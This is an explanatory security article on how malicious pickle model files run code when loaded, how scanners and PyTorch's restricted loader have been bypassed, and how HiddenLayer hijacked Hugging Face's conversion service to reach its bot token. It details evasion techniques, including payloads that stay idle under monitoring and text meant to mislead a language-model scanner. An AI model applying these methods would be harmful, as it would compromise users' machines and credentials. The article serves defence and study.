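# Loading untrusted AI model files in a sandbox without credentials, and discarding the sandbox afterwards

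## How loading a model file can run an attacker's code

A trained AI model comes as one or more files. These mostly contain the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Training a model is expensive, so engineers download models that other people have trained. Hugging Face runs the largest public site for sharing them. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to load model files safely, reports that the site hosted more than 1.8 million models.

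Some model file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers. A program that loads such a file carries out whatever instructions its author put there. The best-known example is pickle, Python's format for saving objects. Engineers who have to open an untrusted file can load it in an isolated environment, or sandbox, keep passwords, keys and network connections out of the sandbox, and destroy the sandbox afterwards.

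### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is a file that stores a model's weights. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for PyTorch, the main software library for building models, describes what checkpoints usually contain. Running a finished model requires only the weights, which PyTorch keeps in a "state dict", a Python dictionary that pairs each layer of the model with its array of numbers. Resuming an interrupted training run also requires the state of the optimizer (the running figures kept by the procedure that adjusts the weights), the number of passes through the training data so far, and the latest measure of error. A checkpoint that includes these is often two to three times as large as the model alone.

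A plain array format could store the weights, but the other items are Python objects of many kinds, which simple formats handle badly. JSON, a common text format for data, can by default represent only some of Python's basic types and no programmer-defined classes. Pickle can save and restore almost any Python object, and it needs no extra installation. In *Never a dill moment* (2021), the security firm Trail of Bits listed these conveniences and found pickle's popularity among people who train models unsurprising. PyTorch's standard save function uses pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that about 45% of popular model repositories on Hugging Face still contained pickle files in March 2025.

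A PyTorch checkpoint is a ZIP archive with several entries, as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains. One folder holds the raw numbers in blocks, with one entry per block. A separate entry, `data.pkl`, holds the pickle, which describes how to assemble those blocks into the object the programmer saved. The part of a many-gigabyte checkpoint that can run code may therefore be very small, and the numbers around it can be genuine.

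### The pickle machine

A comment in Python's source code defines a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine", which is a small interpreter inside Python. The machine reads the file's instructions, called opcodes, in order, carries out each one once, and halts at an instruction named STOP. It keeps its working data in a stack and a memo. Instructions add objects to the top of the stack and remove them from the top. The memo is a numbered store for objects that the machine will need again, such as an array that appears twice in the same model. At STOP, the machine returns the object on top of the stack to the loading program.

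Most of the instructions do nothing more alarming than put a number on the stack or add an item to a list. The machine has no loops, no tests and no arithmetic, and Trail of Bits grant that a reader of this description might reasonably wonder how such a format could be unsafe. The answer lies mainly in two instructions:

- GLOBAL takes the name of a module (a file or package of Python code) and the name of something inside it. It imports the module if necessary and puts the named function or class on the stack.
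- REDUCE takes a function and a bundle of arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result on the stack.

The function that REDUCE calls runs as ordinary Python, outside the pickle machine, so the machine's limited instructions don't restrict what the function can do. By default, GLOBAL will also fetch any name. A few other instructions can do similar things (one creates an instance of a class, and another can call a method that updates an existing object), but GLOBAL and REDUCE are enough to understand the attacks.

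The one real restriction on an attacker is that a pickle stores functions and classes by name only, never their code, as the reference page for Python's *pickle* module explains. The designers chose this so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved by an older version. An attacker's file can therefore only name functions that the victim's computer already has. This restriction is weak, because every Python installation includes functions that pass a command to the operating system and others that run a piece of text as Python code. The attacker can include a program in the file as text and have one of these functions run it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an explanation for the site's users, also says that code in a text argument gets around the ban on code in the pickle.

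This behavior is long known and deliberate, so a patch will not remove it. Versions of Python up to 2.2 checked whether a function was marked as safe before REDUCE called it, but Python 2.3 dropped the check. A comment in the Python source describes the change as "the abandonment of any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted sources might be safe. According to the comment, nobody had done a security analysis good enough to guarantee that safety, and no use of pickle seemed to justify the effort. The current reference page still tells programmers to unpickle only data they trust.

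### How `__reduce__` picks the function

Pickle needs REDUCE because Python cannot rebuild every object by copying its stored attributes back into place; some objects need a function to reconstruct them. A programmer provides for this by giving the class a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. When Python saves an object of that class, it calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When Python loads the file, the pickle machine calls the function.

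Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small imaginary library. Its `Tensor` class (a tensor is an array of numbers) has a `__reduce__` method that returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor` and a file name. The table shows the steps in loading one such object, omitting the bookkeeping instructions.

| Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | imports the library and fetches `read_weights_to_tensor` | the function |
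| push text | adds the file name | the function, the file name |
| make tuple | wraps the file name as a bundle of arguments | the function, the arguments |
| REDUCE | calls the function, which reads the weights | a finished tensor |
| STOP | takes the tensor off the stack and returns it to the program | empty |

Loading works the same way whichever function the file names. An attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function of their choice, save an object of that class, and publish the file. The victim does not need a copy of the class, because the file contains only the function's name and arguments. The attacker can also write the file's instructions by hand, without defining a class.

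Python's reference page includes a harmless example of a hand-written pickle. The pickle names a function that passes commands to the operating system, and the stored argument is a command to print a greeting. When the pickle is loaded, the greeting appears on the screen, followed by the number 0. The 0 is the command's exit code, which REDUCE left on the stack as the file's "object". A program that expected a model would have received this 0 instead and would probably have crashed at once.

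A careful attacker can run code without making the load crash. Trail of Bits inserted an instruction to print a greeting into an ordinary pickle file that held a short list. Loading the altered file printed the greeting and then returned the complete original list. If the file held a model checkpoint instead, the victim would get a working model and see no sign that anything else had happened.

In both demonstrations the inserted code runs before STOP, and so before the loading program receives anything. Checking the loaded object's type or testing whether the model gives sensible answers therefore comes too late. An error during loading doesn't mean the attack failed, because the machine may have called the attacker's function before it reached the instruction that caused the error. Inspecting the file can also run the code, because Python's command for displaying a pickle file's contents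 loads the file. For files from untrusted sources, the Python page points to `pickletools`, which lists the instructions without executing them.

The payload (the attacker's code) can also run after loading has finished. Kellas and colleagues include in their threat model a pickle that replaces one of the model object's methods with a reference to the payload, so that the code runs when the program later uses the model. Sandboxing only the loading step doesn't prevent this if the live object is then passed to a program outside the sandbox. PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, lets a pickle call only functions on an approved list during loading, but many older or more complex checkpoints won't load that way.

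### What the payload can reach

Operating systems generally give permissions to a whole process (a running program) rather than to each function inside it. A function that the pickle machine calls therefore has every permission of the process that opened the file.

The payload can read or change any file that the user's account can. On an engineer's laptop, these files tend to include source code, data sets, credential files and other models. If the process runs with administrator rights, the payload has those too. In a demonstration that Trail of Bits built from an official PyTorch tutorial, loading the altered model listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server.

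The process also has environment variables, which are named settings it receives when it starts. Developers often use them to pass credentials to a program. A credential is a password, token or key that lets a program act on another system, such as by downloading private data or publishing a new version of a model. Most credentials work for whoever holds them, so a payload that copies a token from an environment variable can use it as the program would. If the attacker receives the copy, they can often use it from anywhere.

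Outgoing network traffic, or egress, lets a payload send stolen files and tokens to the attacker, and can also carry commands back. In a "reverse shell", the victim's machine opens a connection to the attacker, who types commands through it. This gets past firewalls that block only incoming connections. Traffic to neighbouring machines can be just as dangerous as traffic to the internet, because systems inside an organisation often trust one another. For example, according to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, its tools for spreading a training job over several machines accept connections from anywhere and carry out the work they receive without any checks. Anyone who can reach those machines on the network can therefore run code on them, so a payload on one machine in a training cluster might need only network access to spread to the others.

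On a rented cloud machine, an attacker's code can also obtain the machine's own credentials. Cloud providers let a customer assign a role to a machine, with permissions such as reading a certain store of files. Programs on the machine get temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service, an internal address that provides information about the machine. This saves developers from storing long-lived keys, but a payload running inside a developer's program can get the same credentials. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, warns that potentially any software running on the machine can view its metadata. The metadata includes the machine's start-up settings, where customers are tempted to put passwords.

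AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that Amazon automatically makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. A payload that stays on the machine can therefore keep collecting them for as long as the role remains attached. The same guide says that the credentials also work from outside the machine if the caller supplies all three parts, so an attacker who copies them can use them elsewhere until they expire. Because Amazon's programming tools fetch these credentials automatically, an engineer who never put a key on the machine may still have left one within the payload's reach.

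Researchers have found malicious pickles on Hugging Face that gathered details of the victim's system, stole credentials and opened reverse shells, as Kellas and colleagues report from earlier studies.

### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do and what a defender can rely on. When someone opens an untrusted model file, the defender controls everything except the file itself, which the attacker controls.

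An attacker who controls the file controls every byte in it, including the names, the descriptions and the pickle instructions. It is sensible to assume that the attacker also knows which software will open the file, since the main libraries are public. The defender chooses the machine, the operating system, the loading library, the account, the network connections, the credentials within reach and how long any of it exists. Kellas and colleagues use nearly the same threat model, in which a trusted library loads a hostile pickle. They exclude attacks through the weights themselves, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave on certain inputs. Isolating the load does not prevent those attacks, because a model with poisoned weights would load normally and give bad answers wherever someone used it afterwards.

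A file from a known source can also be untrusted. Python's warning covers data that someone could have tampered with in transit, and it suggests using a cryptographic signature to detect tampering. However, Hugging Face note that a signed upload guarantees where a file came from, but not that the file is safe. Someone who has broken into a well-known developer's account can sign and publish a malicious file under a name that thousands of people trust.

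A test run in which nothing suspicious happens is weak evidence that a file is safe. Code in a pickle can check its environment before it acts, and Trail of Bits lists the time of day, the machine's name and its network address among the things the code could react to. A payload could therefore do nothing in a sandbox and act on the production server the next morning. The sandbox is much more useful for containing a payload that does act than for testing whether a file is safe to open elsewhere.

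### Isolation, no credentials or network, and discarding

Isolation is meant to keep the payload from reaching the user's own machine or one that runs other jobs. The sandbox is commonly a container or a virtual machine. A container is a set of processes with their own view of files and network, but they share the host machine's operating-system kernel (the core that controls the hardware). A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which generally makes it the stronger barrier. In either, a payload that searches for the engineer's files finds only what someone put into the sandbox. PyTorch's developers write in their policy that "Pytorch models are programs" and prefer that people run untrusted ones in a container or virtual machine. The developers of TensorFlow, Google's library for building models, equate using an untrusted model with running untrusted code. Those of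 llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, say to always isolate untrusted models.

Keeping credentials and network access out of a sandbox limits what a payload can do without escaping. If a container holds a token that can publish files to a company's account, and can connect to the internet, a payload can read the token and use it even if the isolation is perfect. Removing the token prevents this, and blocking outbound connections keeps the payload from using or sending out anything else it finds. Each measure helps when the other fails, because engineers overlook credentials, such as those available through the metadata service, and network rules have gaps. Sensitive data should be kept out too, since PyTorch's policy says not to feed it to an untrusted model even in a sandbox.

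Discarding the sandbox removes what the payload leaves behind. Code that ran for two seconds during loading may have altered an installed library or started a background process. If another job then uses the same environment, with a different customer's data or a valuable token, the payload is already there. Deleting the suspicious file or restarting the program would not undo this. Once the file has been opened, the defender has to treat the whole environment as compromised, even if nothing looked wrong, and create a new one from a clean copy for the next job.

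PyTorch's developers apply this reasoning to their own machines. Their project tests code changes from many outside contributors and, to save resources, reuses some test machines for unrelated changes. An attacker could open a reverse shell during one job and still have access during the next. The developers therefore do not keep secrets in the store that would automatically supply them to these jobs. They build each official release on a cloud machine allocated for that build and given back afterwards, so that an attacker cannot already be on the machine waiting for a release build. These machines handle source code rather than checkpoints, but if models are programs, the difference matters little.

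Destroying the sandbox has no effect on what has already left it. A stolen token works until it expires or its owner revokes it, which is another reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox. Files that the defender copies out, such as converted weights, logs or cached packages, also remain a risk. A payload that controlled the sandbox could have written any of them, so any program that reads them must treat them as untrusted.

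## Checking a file with scanners or PyTorch's restricted loader

Setting up a sandbox for every download takes effort, and most model files are harmless. If a quick check could reliably identify the dangerous ones, engineers could open the rest on their own machines. One kind of check is a scanner, which reads a model file without loading it and reports suspicious content. The other is a restricted loader, such as PyTorch's `weights_only` mode, which loads the file but lets it call only functions on an approved list.

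### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A scanner reads the pickle's instructions, collects the names of the functions and classes the file would import, and compares them with a list. Many scanners rely mainly on a list of forbidden names, such as those of functions that pass commands to the operating system. The best known is picklescan, an open-source program that Hugging Face runs on the files its users upload. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), a study of attacks that get past scanners, reports that Hugging Face's scanner also uses a list of permitted names, and calls such lists inherently incomplete.

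A forbidden list lets through any dangerous function that its maintainers left off. They have to think of every such function in Python and in every library a victim might have installed, while an attacker needs to find only one that they missed. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report over a hundred modules on Python's public package index that can run code.

A permitted list mostly fails by blocking harmless models. The loader refuses any function that isn't on the list, so an attacker gains nothing by finding an obscure one, but a harmless model that uses an unlisted function is refused too. An engineer who needs that model can get rid of the error by changing a setting. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that overly strict lists slow developers down and encourage them to switch the protection off, and that a well-maintained forbidden list is the better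 compromise. JFrog sells a scanner, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the worry that developers will switch the protection off is justified. Kellas and colleagues found that the maintainers of flair, a popular library for analysing text, had disabled PyTorch's restricted loader so that their models would open.

Both kinds of list are also weak because a function's name often doesn't show what a particular file uses it for. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Some legitimate image-recognition models use it to rebuild themselves, so a list that forbids it blocks them, but a list that permits it lets an attacker use it to reach a dangerous function.

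### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of pickle on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last count, in March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories used pickle. Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Many of them also offered the model in safetensors, a format that holds only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, but 4,553 offered only pickle.

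A newer count is much lower, but the two aren't directly comparable. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. It included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier study covered repositories of any age. It also checked the contents of many doubtful files, whereas Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. The low share may well mean that people who publish new models are moving to safer formats. It doesn't show how many older pickle files people still download, and even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

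### The PickleBall study

Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files to see how many ordinary models PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. They used Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, to list the functions and classes in each file without loading it, then compared these with PyTorch's default approved list. They could not download or analyze files from 74 repositories. Of the other 1,426, 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that the restricted loader could not open. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Just 36 functions and classes missing from the approved list caused all the refusals, and many of them came from major libraries such as NumPy.

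The team's remedy, PickleBall, gives each library its own approved list. It builds the list from the library's source code before anyone opens the untrusted file, as follows:

- It starts with the class of model that the engineer expects to load, and adds that class to the list.
- It adds the classes of all the parts that such a model can contain, then the parts of those parts, until it finds nothing new.
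- Where a class has a `__reduce__` method, it adds the function that the method returns.

This produces a long list of names that a pickle may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For the flair library, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module during loading and enforces both lists. If a file tries to import an unlisted name, PickleBall supplies a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets PickleBall load models that contain leftover training records, which aren't used when running the model.

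Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier scanning studies had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to evade scanners. They counted a benign model as loaded by PickleBall only if it gave the same answer to a test input as after an ordinary load. They also ran three existing tools on the same files: ModelScan, a scanner with a forbidden list; ModelTracer, which loads a file and records its behavior; and `weights_only`.

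| Tool | Malicious files stopped or flagged (of 84) | Benign files loaded or passed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| `weights_only` | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

ModelScan's nine misses show the weakness of relying on a list of forbidden functions. Five files called functions that were not on the list. Three used an ordinary-looking function to load a second file that held the payload. The last file's payload came after the first STOP instruction. ModelScan and Python both stop reading there, so the payload needed another malicious program to start it.

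All 95 benign models that `weights_only` refused came from four libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote, and two generations of YOLO, which recognises objects in images. It opened all the benign models from the other twelve libraries. An engineer who works with language models might therefore rarely have trouble with the restricted loader, but one who works with YOLO would soon have to turn it off. YOLO also accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. PickleBall added a median of only 1.75% to loading time, but the team had to adjust the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before its analysis would work.

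The perfect scores against malicious files are weaker evidence than they seem. Nearly all of those files came from scanning studies, so the sample favors attacks that scanners can recognise, and none of the attackers had any reason to try to defeat PickleBall. Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 84 files, ran it in a sandbox and found it harmless, so the two restricted loaders actually stopped 83 malicious files and wrongly refused one more benign file. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that does harm by combining permitted functions in unexpected ways, but they leave open whether one is possible.

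### False alarms and missing verdicts

Scanners have improved since that study, but so have the attacks. Hugging Face's scanner gave results for 8,859 files in Qin and colleagues' sample, labeling 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` legitimately. If a third of files are labeled "caution" and the "unsafe" labels are all false alarms, as in this sample, people will probably learn to ignore both. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and in 2024 Hugging Face's own service ran a model that its scanner had flagged.

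Some scans produce no verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source scanners on 170 synthetic files, grouped into 145 families so that renamed copies would not count twice. They knew whether the files were malicious in 135 of the families. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 of the 135 (49.6%). The families it left undecided included 48 of the 70 malicious ones, which an accuracy figure based only on its verdicts would leave out.

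ModelAudit, another of the three, judged all 135 families and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones. Fickling flagged everything it judged. Running all three together and rejecting any file that one of them flagged gave the same result as ModelAudit alone. The false alarms were on files with custom instructions for rebuilding objects, which are some reason for caution. Since Lan and colleagues constructed all the files themselves, the proportions may be quite different for real downloads. For companies that screen models automatically, JFrog advises removing a model immediately if its scan fails for any reason.

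### The picklescan flaws

An unfinished scan is especially worrying because an attacker can cause one on purpose. JFrog's researchers found three flaws in picklescan, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Two of them arose because picklescan and PyTorch read the same file differently:

- Picklescan chose how to read a file by its extension, while PyTorch looks at the contents. If a malicious pickle had a misleading extension, the scan ended in an error and the payload went undetected, but PyTorch still loaded the file.
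- Each entry in a checkpoint's ZIP archive has a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage. Wrong checksums made picklescan give up, while PyTorch ignored them and loaded the model.
- Picklescan compared the full name of each imported module with its forbidden list. An attacker could reach a dangerous function through an internal part of a forbidden module, and picklescan would then label the import "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

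JFrog reported the flaws on June 29, 2025, and picklescan's maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on September 2. JFrog published the extension flaw in September, in *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025), and described all three flaws on December 2. For the two months before the fix, and longer on systems that were slow to update, someone who knew of the flaws could have published a malicious model that picklescan would not properly flag.

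The fix did not end this type of attack. Qin and colleagues ran then-current versions of picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling on seven files that other researchers had built to exploit differences between scanners and loaders. None of the three tools could scan any of the files.

Their own scanner, DITTO, avoids the mismatch by letting the machine-learning library find the pickle inside the file, as it would in a normal load. DITTO then simulates the pickle's instructions without making any of the risky calls, records the suspicious steps, and uses a language model to assess their purpose. On 959 benign and 92 malicious files, it caught all the malicious ones and raised about seven false alarms per run, while Picklescan falsely flagged 28.7% of the benign files it could scan. DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious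 files. An attacker can also put text in the file to mislead the language model into classifying it as safe. This failed in a preliminary test, but the researchers say a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

### The history of `weights_only`

PyTorch's developers introduced `weights_only` in version 1.13, in November 2022, as an option that programmers had to turn on, and made it the default in version 2.6. Between those releases, PyTorch's documentation described it as safe, and other projects relied on that description.

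Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, then found that a malicious file could run code even with the option on. The flaw is publicly recorded as CVE-2025-32434. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), published on April 18, 2025, rates it critical and lists every version from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, explained that the restricted mode also accepted files in TorchScript, a separate PyTorch format that stores a model's program along with its weights. The part of PyTorch that runs TorchScript had flaws of its own, so even a flawless list of approved pickle functions would not have stopped an attack by this route.

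The flaw undid at least one earlier fix. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, had turned on `weights_only` after a report of malicious models. According to *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, a notice reproduced by the security company Corgea, this did not solve the problem for users of PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

Zhou also found the next flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which was in the restricted loader itself and became public on January 27, 2026. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives two causes. The loader let a pickle apply dictionary instructions to other kinds of object, and it did not properly check that a file's declared amount of data matched the actual amount. A malicious checkpoint could use these gaps to corrupt the program's memory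 and potentially run code. The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says the flaw affects PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, which fixed it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) records that an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation three days after publication.

Because of these two flaws, every PyTorch release before 2.10.0 that offered the restricted mode had at least one known way for a file to attack the machine through it. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, April 2026) describes a memory error that a file could trigger with `weights_only` on. This may be a third flaw or the same as the January one.

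Pradhan and colleagues report a different way around the restriction. A permitted list contains names, and Python looks up each name among the modules it has loaded. In their strongest attack, the attacker replaces a permitted module with their own version, so the loader finds an approved name and calls the attacker's code. The replacement can travel with the model or in a package that the victim installs, so the attack relies partly on other files. It got past `weights_only` and had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners. Qin and colleagues wrote a few months later that nobody had discovered an exploit built by chaining the functions on PyTorch's list. The two reports are compatible because Pradhan and colleagues' attack changes what a permitted name refers to rather than misusing the genuine permitted functions.

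Even a perfect restricted mode would protect only the programs that use it, and most engineers open models through another library. That library's maintainers may have turned the mode off, as flair's did, or its own code may be vulnerable. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports that a Hugging Face library could run code from a malicious checkpoint until version 1.0.26.

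### Loading a file and recording what it does

Because it is hard to predict what a file will do, some tools load it and record its behavior. Dyana, for example, does this in a container. The recording can include the programs the file starts, the network connections it attempts and the files it opens. A misleading file extension or an obscure function name does not help the attacker, because the tool records what the payload does.

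Loading a model rarely requires running a command or opening a connection, so a record of either is strong evidence that the file is malicious. For the same reason, ModelTracer raised no false alarms on the 252 benign models in the PickleBall study. Pradhan and colleagues note that it also found 14 malicious models among 12,793 that its developers examined.

A record with no alarms is much weaker evidence. ModelTracer, for example, missed 40 of the 84 malicious files. It raised an alarm only if the file started another program, used the network in one of two ways or changed a file's permissions. It didn't treat reading and writing files as suspicious, so it missed payloads that did only that. A longer list of suspicious behaviors would catch more of them, but loading a model legitimately involves reading many files, so the tool would have to distinguish reading a library's configuration file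 from reading a stored password.

The payload may also check its surroundings and do nothing while it is being monitored, as Trail of Bits warned. One of Pradhan and colleagues' samples acts only if it finds no signs of a virtual machine. Recording only the load would also miss a payload that runs only when one of the model's methods is called. Analysts can disguise the sandbox, change its clock and run the model on test inputs, but they can't try every condition that an attacker might have chosen.

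Recording what a file does also requires running it, so it can't replace isolation. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison for this reason, calling it unsafe to use on one's own machine.

### Which files still need a sandbox

The restricted loader raises an error when it refuses a file. Most of the files it refuses are probably legitimate models from libraries such as YOLO and flair. An engineer who still wants to open one can either add the missing names to the approved list or turn the restriction off. PyTorch leaves the engineer to judge which names are safe to add, and `getattr` shows how hard that can be. With either option, the file belongs in a sandbox, even if a scanner found nothing wrong with it.

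Files that the restricted loader wrongly accepts are a harder problem, because users can't tell them apart from the safe files it accepts. Before April 2025, a file that exploited the TorchScript flaw would have loaded without an error, like any safe checkpoint. Since users can't pick out only the dangerous files to sandbox, the practical choice is between isolating all untrusted pickle files and isolating none of those that the loader accepts.

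The restricted loader may be good enough for someone with an up-to-date PyTorch who opens a checkpoint from a well-known laboratory on a machine with little to steal. Its known flaws have fixes, exploiting them took skill, and CISA's assessment listed no attacks using the January 2026 flaw. But relying on it is too risky for a service that constantly opens files from strangers, or for a laptop with keys to a company's systems. Two serious flaws in the loader became public within about nine months, and an attacker who finds another may keep it secret.

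The checks are still worth running, preferably inside the sandbox. With `weights_only` on, an attacker needs a flaw in the loader to start the payload, and then still has to get past the sandbox's isolation. A scanner can reject cruder attacks before anyone spends time on them. Qin and colleagues took a similar approach in their research, loading a PyTorch file in an isolated container when it had no valid result from Hugging Face's scanner. If the publisher also offers the weights in safetensors, an engineer can download that version instead of the pickle file, although other files in the repository may still contain code.

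## The bot token in Hugging Face's conversion service (2023–2024)

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022, when its site already hosted many pickle files, and soon set up an online service to convert them. The service had to open files from strangers, so it ran in a container. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious file could run code in the service and contact the internet from it. The program that opened the files also held the access token of an official Hugging Face account, so the malicious code could reach the token without escaping from the container.

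### How the service worked

A user typed the name of a model repository into a web page. The service downloaded the repository's PyTorch file, loaded it, saved the weights as a safetensors file and opened a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can merge, close or ignore. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, including someone else's.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) traced the first recorded conversion to November 7, 2022. At first, pull requests came from the account of whoever had asked for the conversion. From March 2023, they came from a dedicated account, SFconvertbot. This gave them a recognisable official name, but the service now needed the bot's token to do its work.

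Most older models that gained a safetensors version got it through the conversion service. Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 repositories that predated the format's release and were still being updated in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% merged a pull request from the service.

Hugging Face also recommended the service to people who didn't want to open a doubtful file themselves. An older page of its documentation, *I want to use model X but it doesn't have safetensors weights*, explained that anything bad in the file would then be a problem for Hugging Face and not for the user's computer, and added that "we're equipped with dealing with it". This was reasonable advice for users, but it invited the most suspicious files on the site into one program, so it mattered a great deal what that program could access.

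### The audit of March 2023

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library, in a joint project with Hugging Face and Stability AI. Two consultants reviewed it in the week of March 20, 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, most of them about how the library reads and checks safetensors files. The eighth is about `convert.py`, which converts PyTorch files into safetensors files.

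The script called PyTorch's load function without turning on `weights_only`, so a malicious pickle could run any code during the conversion. Dahlgren and colleagues described an attack in which someone uploads a malicious model to Hugging Face, the site converts it, and the attacker's code runs on the site's machines. They rated the attack's difficulty as low, their label for well-known flaws that public tools can exploit. They marked its severity as "undetermined" because they did not know whether Hugging Face had deployed the script or what protected the system if it had.

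The rating made sense, since the same line of code is much riskier in a container that holds a valuable token than in an empty one. But the service had already been running for more than four months, and the bot account dates from the month of the audit. Trail of Bits wrote the report for Hugging Face and other organisations, so it could probably have found out easily where the code was running.

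The auditors recommended that Hugging Face add a warning to the documentation in the short term, and turn on `weights_only` or remove the script in the long term. On April 26, they reviewed the fixes and counted this finding as resolved because Hugging Face had added a warning and a confirmation message, although the script still loaded files in the same unsafe way.

A confirmation message may help a person who runs the script by hand, but Checkmarx's *Free Hugs* points out that a command-line option skips the message, and that an attacker can hide this option in instructions the victim copies. The message doesn't protect the online service, because the web app calls the conversion function directly and never displays the message. By March 2026, the message was advising people who didn't trust a file to use the online service instead.

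The audit's sponsors announced the results in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The title is accurate about the format, which has no place for code. But converting a pickle to safetensors still requires opening the pickle, and the auditors had flagged that step.

### HiddenLayer's test

HiddenLayer published *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* on February 21, 2024, eleven months after the audit. Its researchers began with their own copy of the converter. They took AlexNet, an image-recognition model, and added a payload that printed a short word. The word appeared when the converter loaded the file, so the payload had run. The conversion then failed because the payload made the sizes of the old and new files differ by more than the 1% the script allowed.

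The first payload had run before the size check, in the same Python process, so the researchers wrote a second one that disabled the check. Any code in a running Python program can make a function's name refer to a different function. The second payload made the size check's name refer to a function that accepted the same inputs and raised no error. The script then called this substitute instead of comparing the sizes, and the conversion succeeded.

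They then submitted the altered model to Hugging Face's live service, which converted it and opened a pull request.

Hugging Face wrote the size check to catch faulty conversions. The script that the service was using in March 2026 also has a stricter check, which reopens the new file and compares every array with the original. Neither check protects against a malicious file that runs code when loaded, because both run after the load, in a process that the payload may already control.

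### A credential in an environment variable

The service opened its pull requests from the container where it converted the files, so HiddenLayer expected the bot's credentials to be there too. The converter's source code confirmed this, since it read the token from an environment variable.

Hugging Face had a good reason to keep the token in an environment variable. Anyone could read the service's code, so a token written into it would have been public. The hosting platform stores an environment variable separately from the code and passes it to the program at startup. People who read the code can't see the token, but code that runs inside the program can look it up just as the program does.

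Moving the token elsewhere in the same program would not have helped much. The program could have deleted the variable after reading it, but it would still have needed a copy in memory to open the pull request after the conversion. It could also have fetched the token from a separate password store when needed, but a payload has the program's permissions, so it could usually have fetched the token too.

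Stealing the token also requires a way to send it out of the container. The container had some network access, since it had to download models and open pull requests. The researchers had a malicious model on the live service request a web address they had set up outside Hugging Face, and the request arrived.

HiddenLayer did not take the token. Its researchers showed on the live service that a file could run code, pass through the conversion and contact an outside server, and they inferred that the same code could have stolen the token. That inference is safe because the payload would only have had to read a variable that the program itself used and include it in a request like the one that had worked.

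### How one load can affect the next

HiddenLayer also investigated whether a payload could persist after its own conversion ended. The researchers used their own app instead of the live service. Like the converter, the app used the web software Gradio and ran on Hugging Face's Spaces platform. It ran any code a user entered, as a stand-in for the unsafe load, and contained a function that always returned "Hello World!".

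First they entered code that replaced this function, and the app's response changed to "pwned", hackers' slang for "taken over". They then refreshed the page and entered their original harmless text, but the response was still "pwned". Refreshing had reloaded the page in the browser, but the Python process on the server had kept running with the changed function.

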